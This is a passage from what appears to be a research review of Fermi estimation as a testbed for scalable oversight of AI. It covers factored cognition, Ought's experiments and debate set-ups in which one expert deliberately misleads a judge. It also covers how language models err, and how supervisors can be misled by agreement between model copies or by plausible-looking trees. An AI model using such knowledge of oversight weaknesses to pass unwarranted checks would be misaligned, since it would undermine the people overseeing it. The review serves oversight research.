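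The modest effects are less surprising given the questions, whose answers range from 7 (the kilograms of ice cream an Argentine eats in a year) to 10,800 (the length in metres of a Buenos Aires underground line). None of these answers is extreme by the 1994 standard. Even the population of South America was to be estimated in millions, so the answer is 373. Written out in full, it would have nine digits, and nobody has tested whether that alone would make a tree more useful. The researchers also discarded guesses far from the median, which may have removed some of the large errors that splitting is best at preventing.

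In one example conversation from Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, a group estimated the number of steps inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires. Its members compared the monument to a 20-storey building and allowed 15 steps per floor, which gives 300. Somebody thought that was too many, and they settled on 250. The true number is 206, so the group improved its answer by making an adjustment that a fixed tree doesn't allow. In the contrasting example, a group that only compared guesses also settled on 250.

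Corrections like "too much" were far more common in groups than among people working alone, and they were associated with lower error afterwards. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, so it is tentative. If it holds, it is a problem for factored cognition, because a worker who sees only "How many steps are there on a floor?" has no chance to object that 300 steps is too many.

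Other studies with "Fermi" in the title add little. Burns (2023), in *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford's law*, asked people the same questions with and without sub-questions. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers, where 1 is the most common. Burns expected sub-questions to make estimates more accurate and bring them closer to this pattern, but found support for neither. Splitting may still help on some questions, since gains on those could have been offset by losses on others. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, report a benefit from a "Fermian" strategy, but their participants re-estimated facts about one animal by comparing it with two similar animals, without breaking the question into factors to multiply.

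### The part the experimenters did themselves

Splitting has the most room to help when direct guesses are far off in the same direction and the leaves are quantities people know from experience. The question about car accidents meets both conditions, but direct guesses at the number of presidents had a log error of only 0.09, so splitting could hardly improve them. In the 1994 experiment, estimates made with a tree were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, whatever the size of the answer. If that is typical, a tree is unlikely to help where people can already guess to within a factor of six. An experimenter could easily check how close people get by collecting some direct guesses before building any trees.

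Even on suitable questions, the experiments of 1975 and 1994 show only that students can use a breakdown supplied by researchers, not that they can produce one themselves. Armstrong and colleagues deliberately chose parts that people had fairly good information about and made them roughly equal in importance. Choosing such parts takes skill, and someone who can do it has already solved much of the problem.

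Armstrong and colleagues asked 11 students to split two of the problems themselves and compared them with 11 who were given a tree. The students who made their own trees did worse on both problems, though not significantly. With so few people, the comparison would usually not detect a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations, so students' own trees could be nearly as good as the ones supplied or much worse.

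Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, studied a task closer to the supervisor's. They trained people to check someone else's answer by building their own breakdown of the question. People learned to build complete and useful breakdowns, but wrong beliefs about the facts they put in could seriously bias their judgments. A supervisor who breaks a question down sensibly but fills in false figures may therefore reject a correct answer.

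None of these experiments limited each person to one part of the problem. When the tree was supplied, one person answered every leaf, and so could make the compensating corrections that isolation rules out, or notice that the leaves implied an absurd total. The chatroom groups could discuss the whole question and even change the tree halfway through. The measured gains therefore don't show whether splitting still helps when each person sees only one leaf.

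## How oversight researchers have used Fermi questions

Ought and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute ran a large study of Fermi questions, published in 2018. Each participant got a whole question rather than a single leaf, and the researchers wanted to know whether a computer could predict the answer that person would give after a few minutes' thought.

### Learning slow judgments from fast ones

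The interest in prediction comes from iterated amplification, which alternates between two steps. First, a person answers questions with help from a tree of other workers. This is slow and expensive, so a machine-learning system then trains on the answers until it can give similar ones quickly without the tree. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* calls this second step distillation and presents the project as a simplified test of it, with one person's considered judgment in place of the tree's answer.

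Training takes many examples, and considered judgments are slow to collect. Ought mentions judgments that need five hours of deliberation and research for one training example. A quick guess takes far less time and sometimes agrees with the considered judgment, so the plan was to train on many fast judgments and a few slow ones.

The system also had to detect when its predictions were unreliable. In a talk about its plans, Ought (2018) explains that a computer that replaces some workers in a tree must abstain when its confidence is low, because even a low error rate can cascade. If each replacement independently gives a good answer 98% of the time, all the answers will be good about 90% of the time with five replacements, but only about 13% of the time with 100.

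### Blue whales and clock hands

The questions were Fermi comparisons, which ask whether a quantity is smaller than a given number. Evans and colleagues asked whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They also asked whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. A computer script generated the questions for the pilot study, which helps explain why they are so odd.

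Participants gave a probability that the statement was true. They had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it and a final 180 seconds for a slow judgment, and they could not look anything up. Their error was the squared difference between the probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Someone who gives a true statement 80% has an error of 0.04, and someone who always answers 50% has an error of 0.25. In a parallel task, with longer time limits and a search engine, people judged statements by American politicians.

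The pilot used 250 paid workers per task from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They answered each question after 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds. *Predicting Slow Judgment* (Evans) reports that accuracy on the Fermi comparisons rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest. But the team struggled to design payments that discouraged workers from answering 50% every time without also tempting them to look up the answers. Some of the rise may therefore reflect searching, since 320 seconds is long enough to look up a fact such as the weight of a bushpig.

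For the main experiment, Evans and colleagues used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The Ought web app offered them feedback on their accuracy and on their calibration, meaning whether things they called 90% likely were true about 90% of the time. Cheating would have spoiled their own feedback. The 619 volunteers gave 18,577 judgments on 2,379 questions, but the median volunteer answered only five questions. A third of the judgments were slow ones, or about 2.6 per question.

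### What the computer could predict

Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. One reason may be that people could stop early, so a "slow" judgment sometimes took less than 30 seconds.

Differences in skill were also hard to detect. Evans and colleagues ranked users into groups by accuracy on a random half of the data, then checked how each group did on the other half. They couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of users were all equally good. This was a problem for prediction because their methods, borrowed from film recommendation, rely on finding people with similar patterns of answers.

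The researchers then hid some of the slow judgments and used several methods to predict them. The errors below measure how far each prediction was from the user's slow judgment, whether or not that judgment was right.

| Prediction method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's judgments of the same question | 0.098 |
| Matrix factorisation, a film-recommendation method | 0.102 |
| Average judgment for true or for false statements, given the truth | 0.111 |
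| Neural network | 0.136 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.216 |

Always guessing 50% has a lower error here than the 0.25 it scores against the truth, because many people's answers are close to 50%. Measured by the square root of the error, the best method typically missed a person's slow judgment by about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50%.

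That method pooled the judgments people had already given on the same question, without using the question's wording or the user's identity. It was therefore no use for questions nobody had answered. This is a serious limitation, because a distilled system would have to answer new questions.

Using fast judgments to save money worked somewhat better. When Evans and colleagues removed 97% of the slow judgments from the training data, the lowest error rose from 0.098 to 0.112, so about two-thirds of the advantage over always guessing 50% remained. This is weak support, though, because fast judgments will always substitute well for slow ones if people barely change their minds. They concluded that their data set was "unlikely to be a good testing ground" for the problem.

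### Asking for the number instead

Evans and colleagues thought part of the problem was that the answers contained too little information. Users could choose from 20 probabilities, but they answered many easy questions with 95–100% and many hard ones with 50–55%. They were rarely confidently wrong, so answers to true statements mostly fell between 60% and 100%. The researchers suggested collecting richer responses, such as a number on a continuous scale, a choice among many categories or a piece of text.

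The Moscow question shows that a poor estimate can still produce the right answer to a comparison. The smaller angle at 1:45 is 142.5 degrees and Moscow has roughly 12.5 million people. The product is about 1.8 billion, far above the 15 million in the question. Someone who believes that Moscow has a million people and the angle is 90 degrees gets 90 million, which is 20 times too low, but they still reach the right verdict, possibly with full confidence. If the estimate is graded as a number, its log error is −1.3.

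The log error of an estimate can also show progress that a verdict on a claim does not. Suppose the reference weight for a blue whale is 120,000 kilograms, and a user's estimate goes from 1 million to 400,000 to 150,000 as the time limits pass. The user rejects the claim "less than 50,000" all three times, while the log error falls from 0.92 to 0.52 to 0.10.

The change would be easy because the quantity on the left of each comparison already has a computed value, so an experimenter could delete the "less than 50,000" and ask for the weight. The project's public repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, includes a script for generating more questions, but someone would have to collect new answers. Some of the questions wouldn't suit a log score. One from the pilot takes the production budget of a *Star Wars* film in millions and subtracts the value of some coins in cents and the top speed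 of a horsefly. Someone who estimates these at 100, 32 and 90 gets −22, which has no real logarithm.

Log scoring would also leave several of the project's problems unsolved. It can detect small improvements from extra thinking time, but it can't make that time more useful. Someone who knows nothing about whales may have nothing to add after the first 15 seconds. Evans and colleagues recommended tasks where each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer.

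It also wouldn't show who is good at estimating after only five questions each. The earlier sample-size calculation implies that distinguishing a typical error of a factor of 10 from one of a factor of 5.6 would take about 112 questions per person. Numerical errors can be very informative with enough answers, but volunteers on a quiz site won't supply as many as the 2.51 million used in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. That paper separates the error that a model repeats on a question from the scatter between its attempts. For the median model, the repeated part accounts for about 91% of the variance.

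Looking up answers would become more tempting too. Ought wanted a system that could tell when to abstain, so its participants would have to give a range as well as a number, and the experimenter could grade the range with an interval score.

One obstacle has shrunk since 2018. Evans and colleagues had fewer than 2,500 questions and couldn't get a language model to learn from the wording without overfitting, meaning it learned the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. They expected better results from a model with enough language and reasoning ability to predict the true answers. Today's language models can at least attempt a Fermi question they have never seen.

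### Reading passages and programming relays

In late 2018, Ought tested whether isolated people could solve a problem together. It ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, a web app that gave each sub-question its own workspace. Each session had seven to ten participants, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, and no session used Fermi questions.

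A question that took one person 5–10 minutes took Ought's groups at least one to two hours. Ought reports that the groups solved only a few of the problems they attempted, though it believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time. The usual limit of 90 seconds per workspace made people frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. To save time, Ought added "oracles", participants with full information who answered the less interesting sub-questions. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and warned that the sessions were mainly practice in running such experiments.

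Reading passages are a harder test of isolation than most Fermi questions. A worker who sees a fragment of a passage may not know who is speaking or whether a remark is ironic, whereas "How many days are there in a week?" needs no context. But Fermi trees take far less work. At 90 seconds per worker, the five-worker tree for the school's water takes seven and a half minutes of work, so eight people could in theory complete about 60 such trees in an hour, enough for a meaningful average.

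In Ought's other experiment, Relay, participants worked in sequence rather than in a tree. Each person spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle from the website Project Euler, then left notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in all, and solved four of them.

This apparently poor result for divided work is hard to interpret because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone even with unlimited time, and nobody measured how many. Participants also inherited bugs from strangers. Ought noticed that it helped to spend part of a turn simplifying the problem for the next person and writing tests for the finished parts, but didn't think it had learned anything substantial about how best to divide the work.

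As with the Fermi comparisons, the scoring discarded information. The other 36 puzzles count as failures whether the last participant was one line from the answer or had made no progress. If the same relay had used a Fermi question and recorded an estimate at every handover, the change in log error would have shown whether each participant moved the group closer to the answer or further from it.

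### Later experiments that come close

In 2019, Ought switched from dividing a task to dividing the evaluation of someone else's answer. In the set-up Ought (2019) describes, a judge has to decide what a music critic thinks of an album but can read only 650 characters. Two experts who have read the whole review propose answers, and one of them is trying to mislead the judge. When the judge asks a follow-up question, a different judge chooses between the experts' answers to it. This set-up is closer to oversight than the Fermi comparisons were, because the judge has to deal with a dishonest expert. However, each judge still chooses between only two options.

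Two-option questions remained common in later work. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker language models to judge stronger ones, and the judges chose between two answers. Ought moved towards numerical answers after it finished its evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. It built a forecasting tool called Elicit, and in *Delegate a forecast* its staff offered to answer other people's questions about continuous quantities by giving probability distributions. They were also trying to break forecasting into smaller steps, but forecasters often have to wait months for a reference answer.

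Searches up to December 2026 found no published experiment in which isolated workers, whether people or models, each answered one part of a Fermi tree. One may exist, perhaps under a different name. The searches did find studies that isolated workers or used Fermi questions, but not both.

In *Hermes* (2026), one language model assigns tasks to others, which work in isolation, without the original problem or the history of the work. The first model receives only their short reports and combines them into an answer. This setup is very close to Ought's workspaces, with models in place of people, so an experimenter could run Fermi trees in much the same way.

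*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* also has models answer sub-questions in separate contexts. It finds that splitting questions makes the written reasoning a more faithful account of why the model gave its answer, while accuracy stays good. That would help with Fermi questions, where a supervisor needs to know that the estimate came from the answers to the sub-questions. But the tests measure the share of questions answered correctly, so they don't show how numerical errors combine.

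Exact arithmetic is a poor substitute for Fermi questions. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on nested arithmetic expressions and found more mistakes as the nesting got deeper. GPT-3 got only about 15% of even the shallowest expressions right when it answered directly. In exact arithmetic, one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. In a Fermi product, a leaf that is 20% too high makes the root 20% too high, and the estimate is still useful. Failures on exact arithmetic may therefore make isolated work look less promising than it would be for estimation.

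Other studies use Fermi questions but don't isolate workers from the rest of the problem. *Chain of Mindset* (2026) works through a Fermi problem by switching between modes of reasoning. It uses one mode to draw a picture that makes the proportions concrete, another to settle an ambiguity and a third to do the calculation. A single coordinating agent directs all three, so no part of the work depends on a worker who can't see the rest.

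Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, gave each realFP question to up to 30 copies of a model without dividing it among them. Averaging the copies' estimates reduced the error by only about 6%. A single copy was within one order of magnitude of the reference answer on 31.6% of questions, while at least one of the 30 was that close on 57.3%. Some of those hits must be luck, because 30 scattered guesses are more likely than one to include a close one. A supervisor who could recognise the best estimate in each group would still do much better than averaging. Checking each estimate leaf by leaf might help with that, but the study combined only the final numbers.

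## How language models err on Fermi questions

In 2021, the language model T5 did slightly worse on realFP than a baseline that always answers 1,000. Kalyan and colleagues tested T5 with and without supporting facts, and the table gives the best fp-score of any version.

| What T5 received | Direct answer | Its own program |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| The question and 20 facts, some irrelevant | 0.17 | 0.23 |
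| The question and only the relevant facts | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Given only the question, T5 wrote programs that scored almost nothing. About three quarters of the programs ran, so bad syntax was not the main problem. Most of the programs contained a single operation, and some of the sub-questions were meaningless, such as "What is the cost of US?"

Giving T5 the facts did not improve its direct answers but raised the score of its programs ninefold. Splitting the question therefore helped only when the model was given the values for the leaves, and the list of facts also revealed much of the tree. Kalyan and colleagues write that running the program gave the best score in every setting, but their results for the setting with only the question contradict this.

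Later models did much better without special training. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* reports scores of 0.398 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.439 for Llama 3 70B and 0.466 for GPT-4 Turbo with no facts or instructions provided. More detailed prompts, which each model wrote for itself, raised the best score to 0.500.

The paper also finds that all three models did better on "standard" questions, which are clear and concise, than on "specific" ones. But the figures for two of the models are inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.511 on standard questions and 0.467 on specific ones, yet its overall score was 0.466, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts. For GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, every "specific" score is within 0.002 of the overall score, so the column may contain the overall scores by mistake. If it does, the real gap is larger than the published one. Part of the gap may arise because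 unclear questions probably have less reliable reference answers.

Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a results page from a group building a new Fermi benchmark, reports a May 2026 run in which an unnamed frontier model averaged 0.606 on 557 test questions. The model's median score was 0.737, which corresponds to a miss by a factor of about 6. That is much better than T5 but only somewhat better than gpt-oss-20b, the best small model in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, whose median miss was a factor of about 9.

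The gap may be narrow partly because a better model can't earn points on a question with a bad reference answer. Sentinel warns that some of the answers are wrong, and nobody had yet separated the low scores caused by the model's mistakes from those caused by errors in the answer key. Companies have also released stronger models since May. There seems to be no published realFP score for a frontier model with a search engine, and such a score would be hard to interpret because the answers are online.

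### A year's concrete in the Grand Canyon

Sentinel (2026) shows a modern model's full, mistaken answer to one question: what fraction of the Grand Canyon would a year's production of concrete fill? The reference solution starts from 4.0 to 4.2 billion tonnes of cement a year. At about 350 kilograms of cement per cubic metre of concrete, that makes 11.7 billion cubic metres, or 0.28% of the canyon's 4.17 trillion.

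The model's tree was sound. It multiplied the canyon's length, width and depth, allowed for the sloping sides, and got a volume within about 10% of the official figure. It then put concrete production at 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes a year and divided by the density of concrete. The final answer was about 0.05%, six times too low, which is a log error of −0.78. (The page gives −1.78 because it uses natural logarithms.)

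Nearly all of the error is in one leaf. The reference figures imply about 28 billion tonnes of concrete, while the middle of the model's range is 4.2 billion, which is almost exactly the world's output of *cement*. The model probably used the cement figure for concrete. A supervisor who searched for "4 billion tonnes" would find that figure in official statistics and might approve the leaf without noticing that the figure is for cement.

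The model also gave a range for its answer, only about a factor of two either way. The reference answer is three times higher than the top of that range.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Epstein and colleagues measured this kind of overconfidence on 500 Science Olympiad questions. They tested small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, which they call Grok-3-mini in the text and Grok 4 Fast in the score table. The models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time.

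Asking for more confidence barely changed how often the intervals contained the truth. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time when the target was 90%, 59% when it was 95%, and 64% when it was 99%. Its interval score at the 99% level implies that when an interval missed, the truth was on average about three orders of magnitude outside it.

The researchers corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses past misses to decide how much to widen them. They took 500 other questions with known answers and measured how far each true exponent fell outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if it fell inside. For a 99% interval, the method takes the fifth-largest of these distances and widens every new interval by that distance at each end. If that distance were 10 orders of magnitude, the interval [4, 6] would become [−6, 16].

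The method works because a new question from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so the chance that its miss is larger than the chosen one is at most 1%. Coverage rose to almost exactly the intended level, and the average interval score at the 99% level fell by 59% according to the score table, or 54% according to the abstract.

The correction would help a supervisor less than the coverage figures suggest. It widens every interval by the same amount, regardless of how reliable the model's estimate is. It also needs reference answers to similar questions, which a supervisor may not have for the work that most needs checking.

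Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible exponent as its first output. These intervals contained the true answer 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% of the time at the 99% level. The probabilities were therefore a better measure of the model's uncertainty than the intervals it wrote out, but the 90% intervals built from them scored worse than the written ones because the added width outweighed the gain in coverage.

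Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with a "perception tunnel" hypothesis, in which a model has a broad distribution of possible answers but bases each interval on a random slice of it, as if that slice were the whole distribution. If the slices hold 65% of the distribution, the model's intervals could never contain the true answer much more than 65% of the time, whatever confidence level the user asked for. The hypothesis predicts that repeated requests would produce intervals in different places, and that combining their outer ends would recover the full range. Epstein and colleagues prove this under their assumptions but don't report an experiment that tests it, so the main evidence for the hypothesis is still the plateau it was meant to explain.

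Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, may judge their own uncertainty better than chat models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to estimate the probability that the prediction was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. The five reasoning models were 53.5% confident on average and right 54.2% of the time, while the six chat models were 66.5% confident and right 52.8% of the time.

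However, most people's ages at death span less than two orders of magnitude, and life tables are public. Even on this task, the models were badly overconfident in the hard cases. When a guess had to be within a year of the truth, they averaged 34.2% confidence but were right 9.6% of the time.

Renda and colleagues found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy on the less familiar statistics in OpenEstimate, even for the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini. The estimates were about as accurate as an average of five random records. For example, o4-mini came closer to the truth than that average on 74% of the health statistics, but only on 37% of the salary statistics. These results suggest that checking the leaves the model is least sure of, as a supervisor with time for only a few would naturally do, is a poor way to find the bad estimates.

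### The error that every copy repeats

If a model can't say when it is wrong, a supervisor might ask it several times and see whether the answers agree. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tests this at scale. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to 529 realFP questions from 15 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They split the log error of each answer into three parts:

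log error = overall bias + item-level error + residual

The *overall bias* is the model's average log error across all questions. The *item-level error* is the additional error shared by all its answers to one question. The *residual* is the remaining error, which varies from one attempt to the next.

Suppose a model's overall bias is +0.3, and the geometric mean of its answers to the school question is 650,000 litres, ten times too high. The shared log error is +1.0, of which 0.3 is overall bias and 0.7 is item-level error. If one attempt gives 1.3 million litres, its log error is +1.3 and its residual is +0.3. Averaging many attempts removes the residual, but the pooled answer is still ten times too high.

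Item-level error made up 0.906 of the variance in the median model's log error. Averaging 30 answers divides only the other 0.094 by 30, so the total falls from 1 to 0.909. In mean squared error, 30 answers are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. The main reported measure, absolute log error capped at 5, fell by even less.

| Question set | Item-level share of variance | Error removed by pooling 30 answers | Error removed if answers were unbiased on each question |
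|---|---|---|---|
| realFP | 0.906 | 1.7% | 74–79% |
| Science Olympiad | 0.887 | 1.0% | 57–76% |
| MARBLES | 0.763 | 2.1% | 81–85% |

The first two columns of figures are medians across models. The last shows what pooling a model's attempts could achieve if they were scattered around the true answer.

The gains were small because the copies' answers scattered around the same wrong number. The copies had not communicated, so they could not have influenced one another. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error for each question and run, the residuals of two copies were practically uncorrelated, meaning that the random error in one attempt did not help predict the random error in the next.

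The study doesn't establish where the wrong number comes from. A model may have learned it from its training text, the question may be ambiguous, or the reference answer may be bad. The label audit suggests that bad reference answers are not the main cause.

### Pooling, mixing and debate

Chuang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They report that taking the median of 30 answers to each MARBLES question, instead of the model's single most likely answer, greatly reduced error for some models. Llama 3.1 70B's average error fell from 6.55 to 0.49, although GPT-4's fell only from 1.04 to 1.00.

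These are percentage errors written as fractions, so a few huge overestimates can dominate the average, while a median discards them. Answering zero to every question would score 1.00, the same as GPT-4 after pooling.

Fortuna and Bertalanič reran the 15 questions with their own models and scoring. Pooling 30 answers reduced gpt-oss-20b's error by 21.7%, far more than the median model's. Item-level error made up only 19% of gpt-oss-20b's variance on MARBLES, so its answers were scattered around a point close to the truth. Pooling is worth trying where a model's answers vary a lot, but they didn't on most questions in the larger sets.

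Making the answers vary more by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, didn't help much. Raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 made the spread of answers about four times as wide in the four models tested, but the error of a team of ten changed by less than 1%.

A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of each one. But different models also tend to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula for copies, 30 different models would be equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. None of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

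Five copies of each model also debated their answers. After answering alone, each copy had two chances to revise its answer after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. The typical spread among the five copies, measured by the range of the middle half of their answers, fell by 93%, from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 1.03. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same final answer on at least half of the questions.

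The whole procedure reduced item-level error by only 2.1% compared with a single answer, and it required 15 times as much generation. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much on realFP, but their answers spread further apart. The small gain in accuracy therefore came from a second look at the problem, while the discussion brought the answers together. A software fault had shown some copies garbled versions of their teammates' numbers, but excluding the affected teams didn't change these results.

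After the debate, a supervisor who saw only the final answers would be more impressed than before, but would have almost no more reason to be.

### Drawn towards a million

Part of the error that models share depends on the size of the quantity. All 15 models, on average, overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line to each model's errors, and the typical line crossed zero at a true value of about 10^6.3, or 2 million. The slopes ranged from −0.21 to −0.48. With a slope of −0.37, a model's estimate rises by a factor of about 4 when the true value rises by a factor of 10. If that line crosses zero at 10^6.3, the model will underestimate a true value of 10¹² by a factor of about 130 and overestimate a true value of 100 by a factor of about 40.

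Some of this compression is what a sensible but ignorant estimator would produce. An estimator who knows nothing about a question does best by answering near the middle of the plausible range, and one who knows a little should move only part of the way towards an extreme. Compression may therefore not be an error that a supervisor can correct by stretching the estimates.

The paper's attempt to correct the estimates supports this. A formula that predicts the true value from the model's estimate was fitted to nine tenths of the questions, then applied to the rest. The fitted slope was below one, so the formula pulled extreme estimates even closer to the middle. Estimates are usually too low when the true answer is huge, but many estimates are huge only by mistake. A supervisor sees only the estimate, so one who receives an estimate of 10¹² has no reason to raise it.

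The compression trend explains a median of 17% of the variance in item-level error. Most of that error is specific to the individual question, as with cement and concrete.

It is unclear how much of the pattern holds in stronger models. The frontier model that Sentinel tested scored worst on very small and very large answers, with 0.391 on answers below 1 and 0.530 on answers above a billion, compared with 0.671 on answers between 1 and 1,000. But these scores don't show whether its estimates were too high or too low, and mismatched units could explain some of the errors. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, two of the more accurate models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-27B, had slopes close to zero on the Science Olympiad questions, though not on realFP. That is what one would expect if compression weakens as models learn more about the quantities.

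### Whether splitting helps a model

Trees helped people most on very large numbers, which they could replace with smaller, more familiar ones. A model that compresses magnitudes might benefit similarly, but the arithmetic makes this less promising than it first seems.

If the same line, with a slope of −0.37 and a crossing point of 10^6.3, applied to every leaf as well as to the root, a direct estimate of 10¹² would have a log error of −2.1. Splitting the quantity into two factors of a million would almost remove the bias, since each would have an error of only +0.11. Splitting it into four factors of a thousand would give each an error of +1.22, and the product would be more than 70,000 times too high. Splitting too far would replace one underestimate with several overestimates, because the line predicts overestimates for quantities below the crossing point.

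The same formula applies only to quantities that the model has to guess. It would give about 730 days in a week, but the model knows there are 7. So a tree helps a model escape compression when the leaves are facts it has learned, and can make the estimate worse when they are further guesses. Extreme size alone is no better a guide to whether a tree will help a model than it was for people.

Few studies have tested splitting directly, and their results are mixed. In six of their models, Fortuna and Bertalanič compared a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning with one that asked for a chain of factors. The factor prompt lowered the capped error by 0.20 orders of magnitude. But it also included instructions to track units and powers of ten, which could explain the gain, and the models still gave the final number before the factors.

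In another test, five models each received a different method, such as finding upper and lower bounds or working backwards from the units. Team error fell by 0.10 orders of magnitude, but the improvement was no longer significant after correction for six comparisons. One of the five methods told the model not to split the quantity into parts, so the experiment tested varied methods more than decomposition.

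The calculator test most closely resembled a real decomposition tree, and listing factors in it raised the error by 0.54. The share of answers that missed by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Giving the models a list of constants, such as the world's population and the density of water, raised the error by another 0.28. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that a product of several wrong factors is "less bounded than one wrong intuition".

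The factor lists had one possible advantage. The variance of their item-level error was only half that of the ordinary prompt, although their answers scattered far more. If that difference were real, averaging enough factor lists might eventually beat averaging ordinary answers. The authors warn against this reading, because capping errors at 5 artificially shrinks the item-level variance when answers scatter so widely. Testing it would require running much larger teams.

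A fair comparison is also harder to set up than it was in 2021. T5 gave either a number or a program. The model in the Grand Canyon example wrote its own tree when asked to show its reasoning, and a reasoning model may build one before it produces any visible output. To get a direct estimate, an experimenter would have to turn off the reasoning and allow only a number. The size of the reference tree may not matter much, since the frontier model scored 0.608 on questions with at most two solution steps and 0.602 on those with five or more.

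### A tree staffed by copies

Agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence of accuracy. On a typical realFP question, the middle half of five answers spanned a factor of 1.6, while the median error was a factor of about 70. Suppose a supervisor fills the school tree with copies of one model and asks five of them for the litres of water each student uses. If all five answer 50, the supervisor has learned what this model tends to answer, which one copy would have shown nearly as well. Agreement is even weaker evidence after the copies have been given one another's answers.

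Disagreement is more useful than agreement, as it is with two trees, because the supervisor can use it to decide where to look. Agreement between different models is somewhat stronger evidence than agreement between copies of one model, although different models also share some errors.

Copies that answer *different* leaves raise another problem, because any overall bias they share adds up when their answers are multiplied. Every model in the main experiment had a positive average error on realFP, though for five of the 15 this could have been due to chance.

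The study doesn't show whether that bias carries over to leaves. Fortuna and Bertalanič pooled answers to whole questions, and never had one copy estimate the litres per student and another the number of students. A leaf may be much easier than a typical realFP question, so its item-level error could be small even if the root's is large. They also didn't measure whether a copy that overestimates one leaf of a tree tends to overestimate the others, which must be known to use the formula for the root's variance.

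They also turned off the models' reasoning modes and tested no closed or frontier models. They suggest that longer reasoning, or looking up a reference value for each factor, might reduce the error that copies of a model share, but they tested neither. Looking up reference values is a leaf lookup, and it would have caught the cement error only if somebody had read the label as well as the number.

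## What a success would show when the breakdown is easy

Suppose five isolated workers estimate the school's weekly water use and come within 10% of the reference answer, without looking it up or remembering it. A sceptic could accept the result and still deny that it is evidence about oversight, because the question was too easy to break down. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone can see how to split the question into days, students and litres per student.
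2. Each leaf makes sense on its own, so isolating the workers costs them nothing.
3. Multiplying the answers takes no judgment.
4. The success therefore shows that people can share out a multiplication. It doesn't show that they can share out work in which the hard part is choosing the pieces or deciding what they add up to.

Ought ran into this problem in its 2018 sessions on reading comprehension. Participants could obviously answer some sub-questions by splitting them further, so the researchers learned little from watching them do it. Ought therefore gave those sub-questions to its fully informed "oracles". By that standard, an oracle could answer the whole school question.

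A more extreme case comes from Ought's programming work in the same months. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, wrote a program called Affable that records how a person splits a question and reuses the steps later. Elkins tried it on the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language for computation. After a person had worked through two small expressions, the program could evaluate every later one without help. When the rules for splitting are this regular, people contribute almost nothing after the first few examples, so further successes are no evidence about human judgment. The rules for splitting template questions such as "How many x fit in y?" are nearly as regular.

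### A near-perfect score for a meaningless tree

Workers can get a good score without finding the easy breakdown. T5's estimate of the number of people in the air over Europe got an fp-score of 0.98, although it came from a meaningless program about "stations in Europe".

Kalyan and colleagues print a program by T5 that has the same form as the reference program, with two sub-questions and a multiplication. The first sub-question is how many flights there are in the US, which T5 answers with a number of people. The second is how many people are in the air at any moment, which it answers with 10. The program would pass an automatic check of its final number, and also a check that compared its form with the reference program's. But anyone who read the second sub-question and its answer would reject the program, since a single airliner carries more than 10 people.

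Kalyan and colleagues attribute such results to "lucky coincidence", and their averages support this. When T5 had to find its own facts, its programs scored only 0.04 on average, so at most about one in 25 could have done as well as this one. An easy set of trees would therefore explain a high average over hundreds of questions much better than luck would.

### Questions that only specialists can answer

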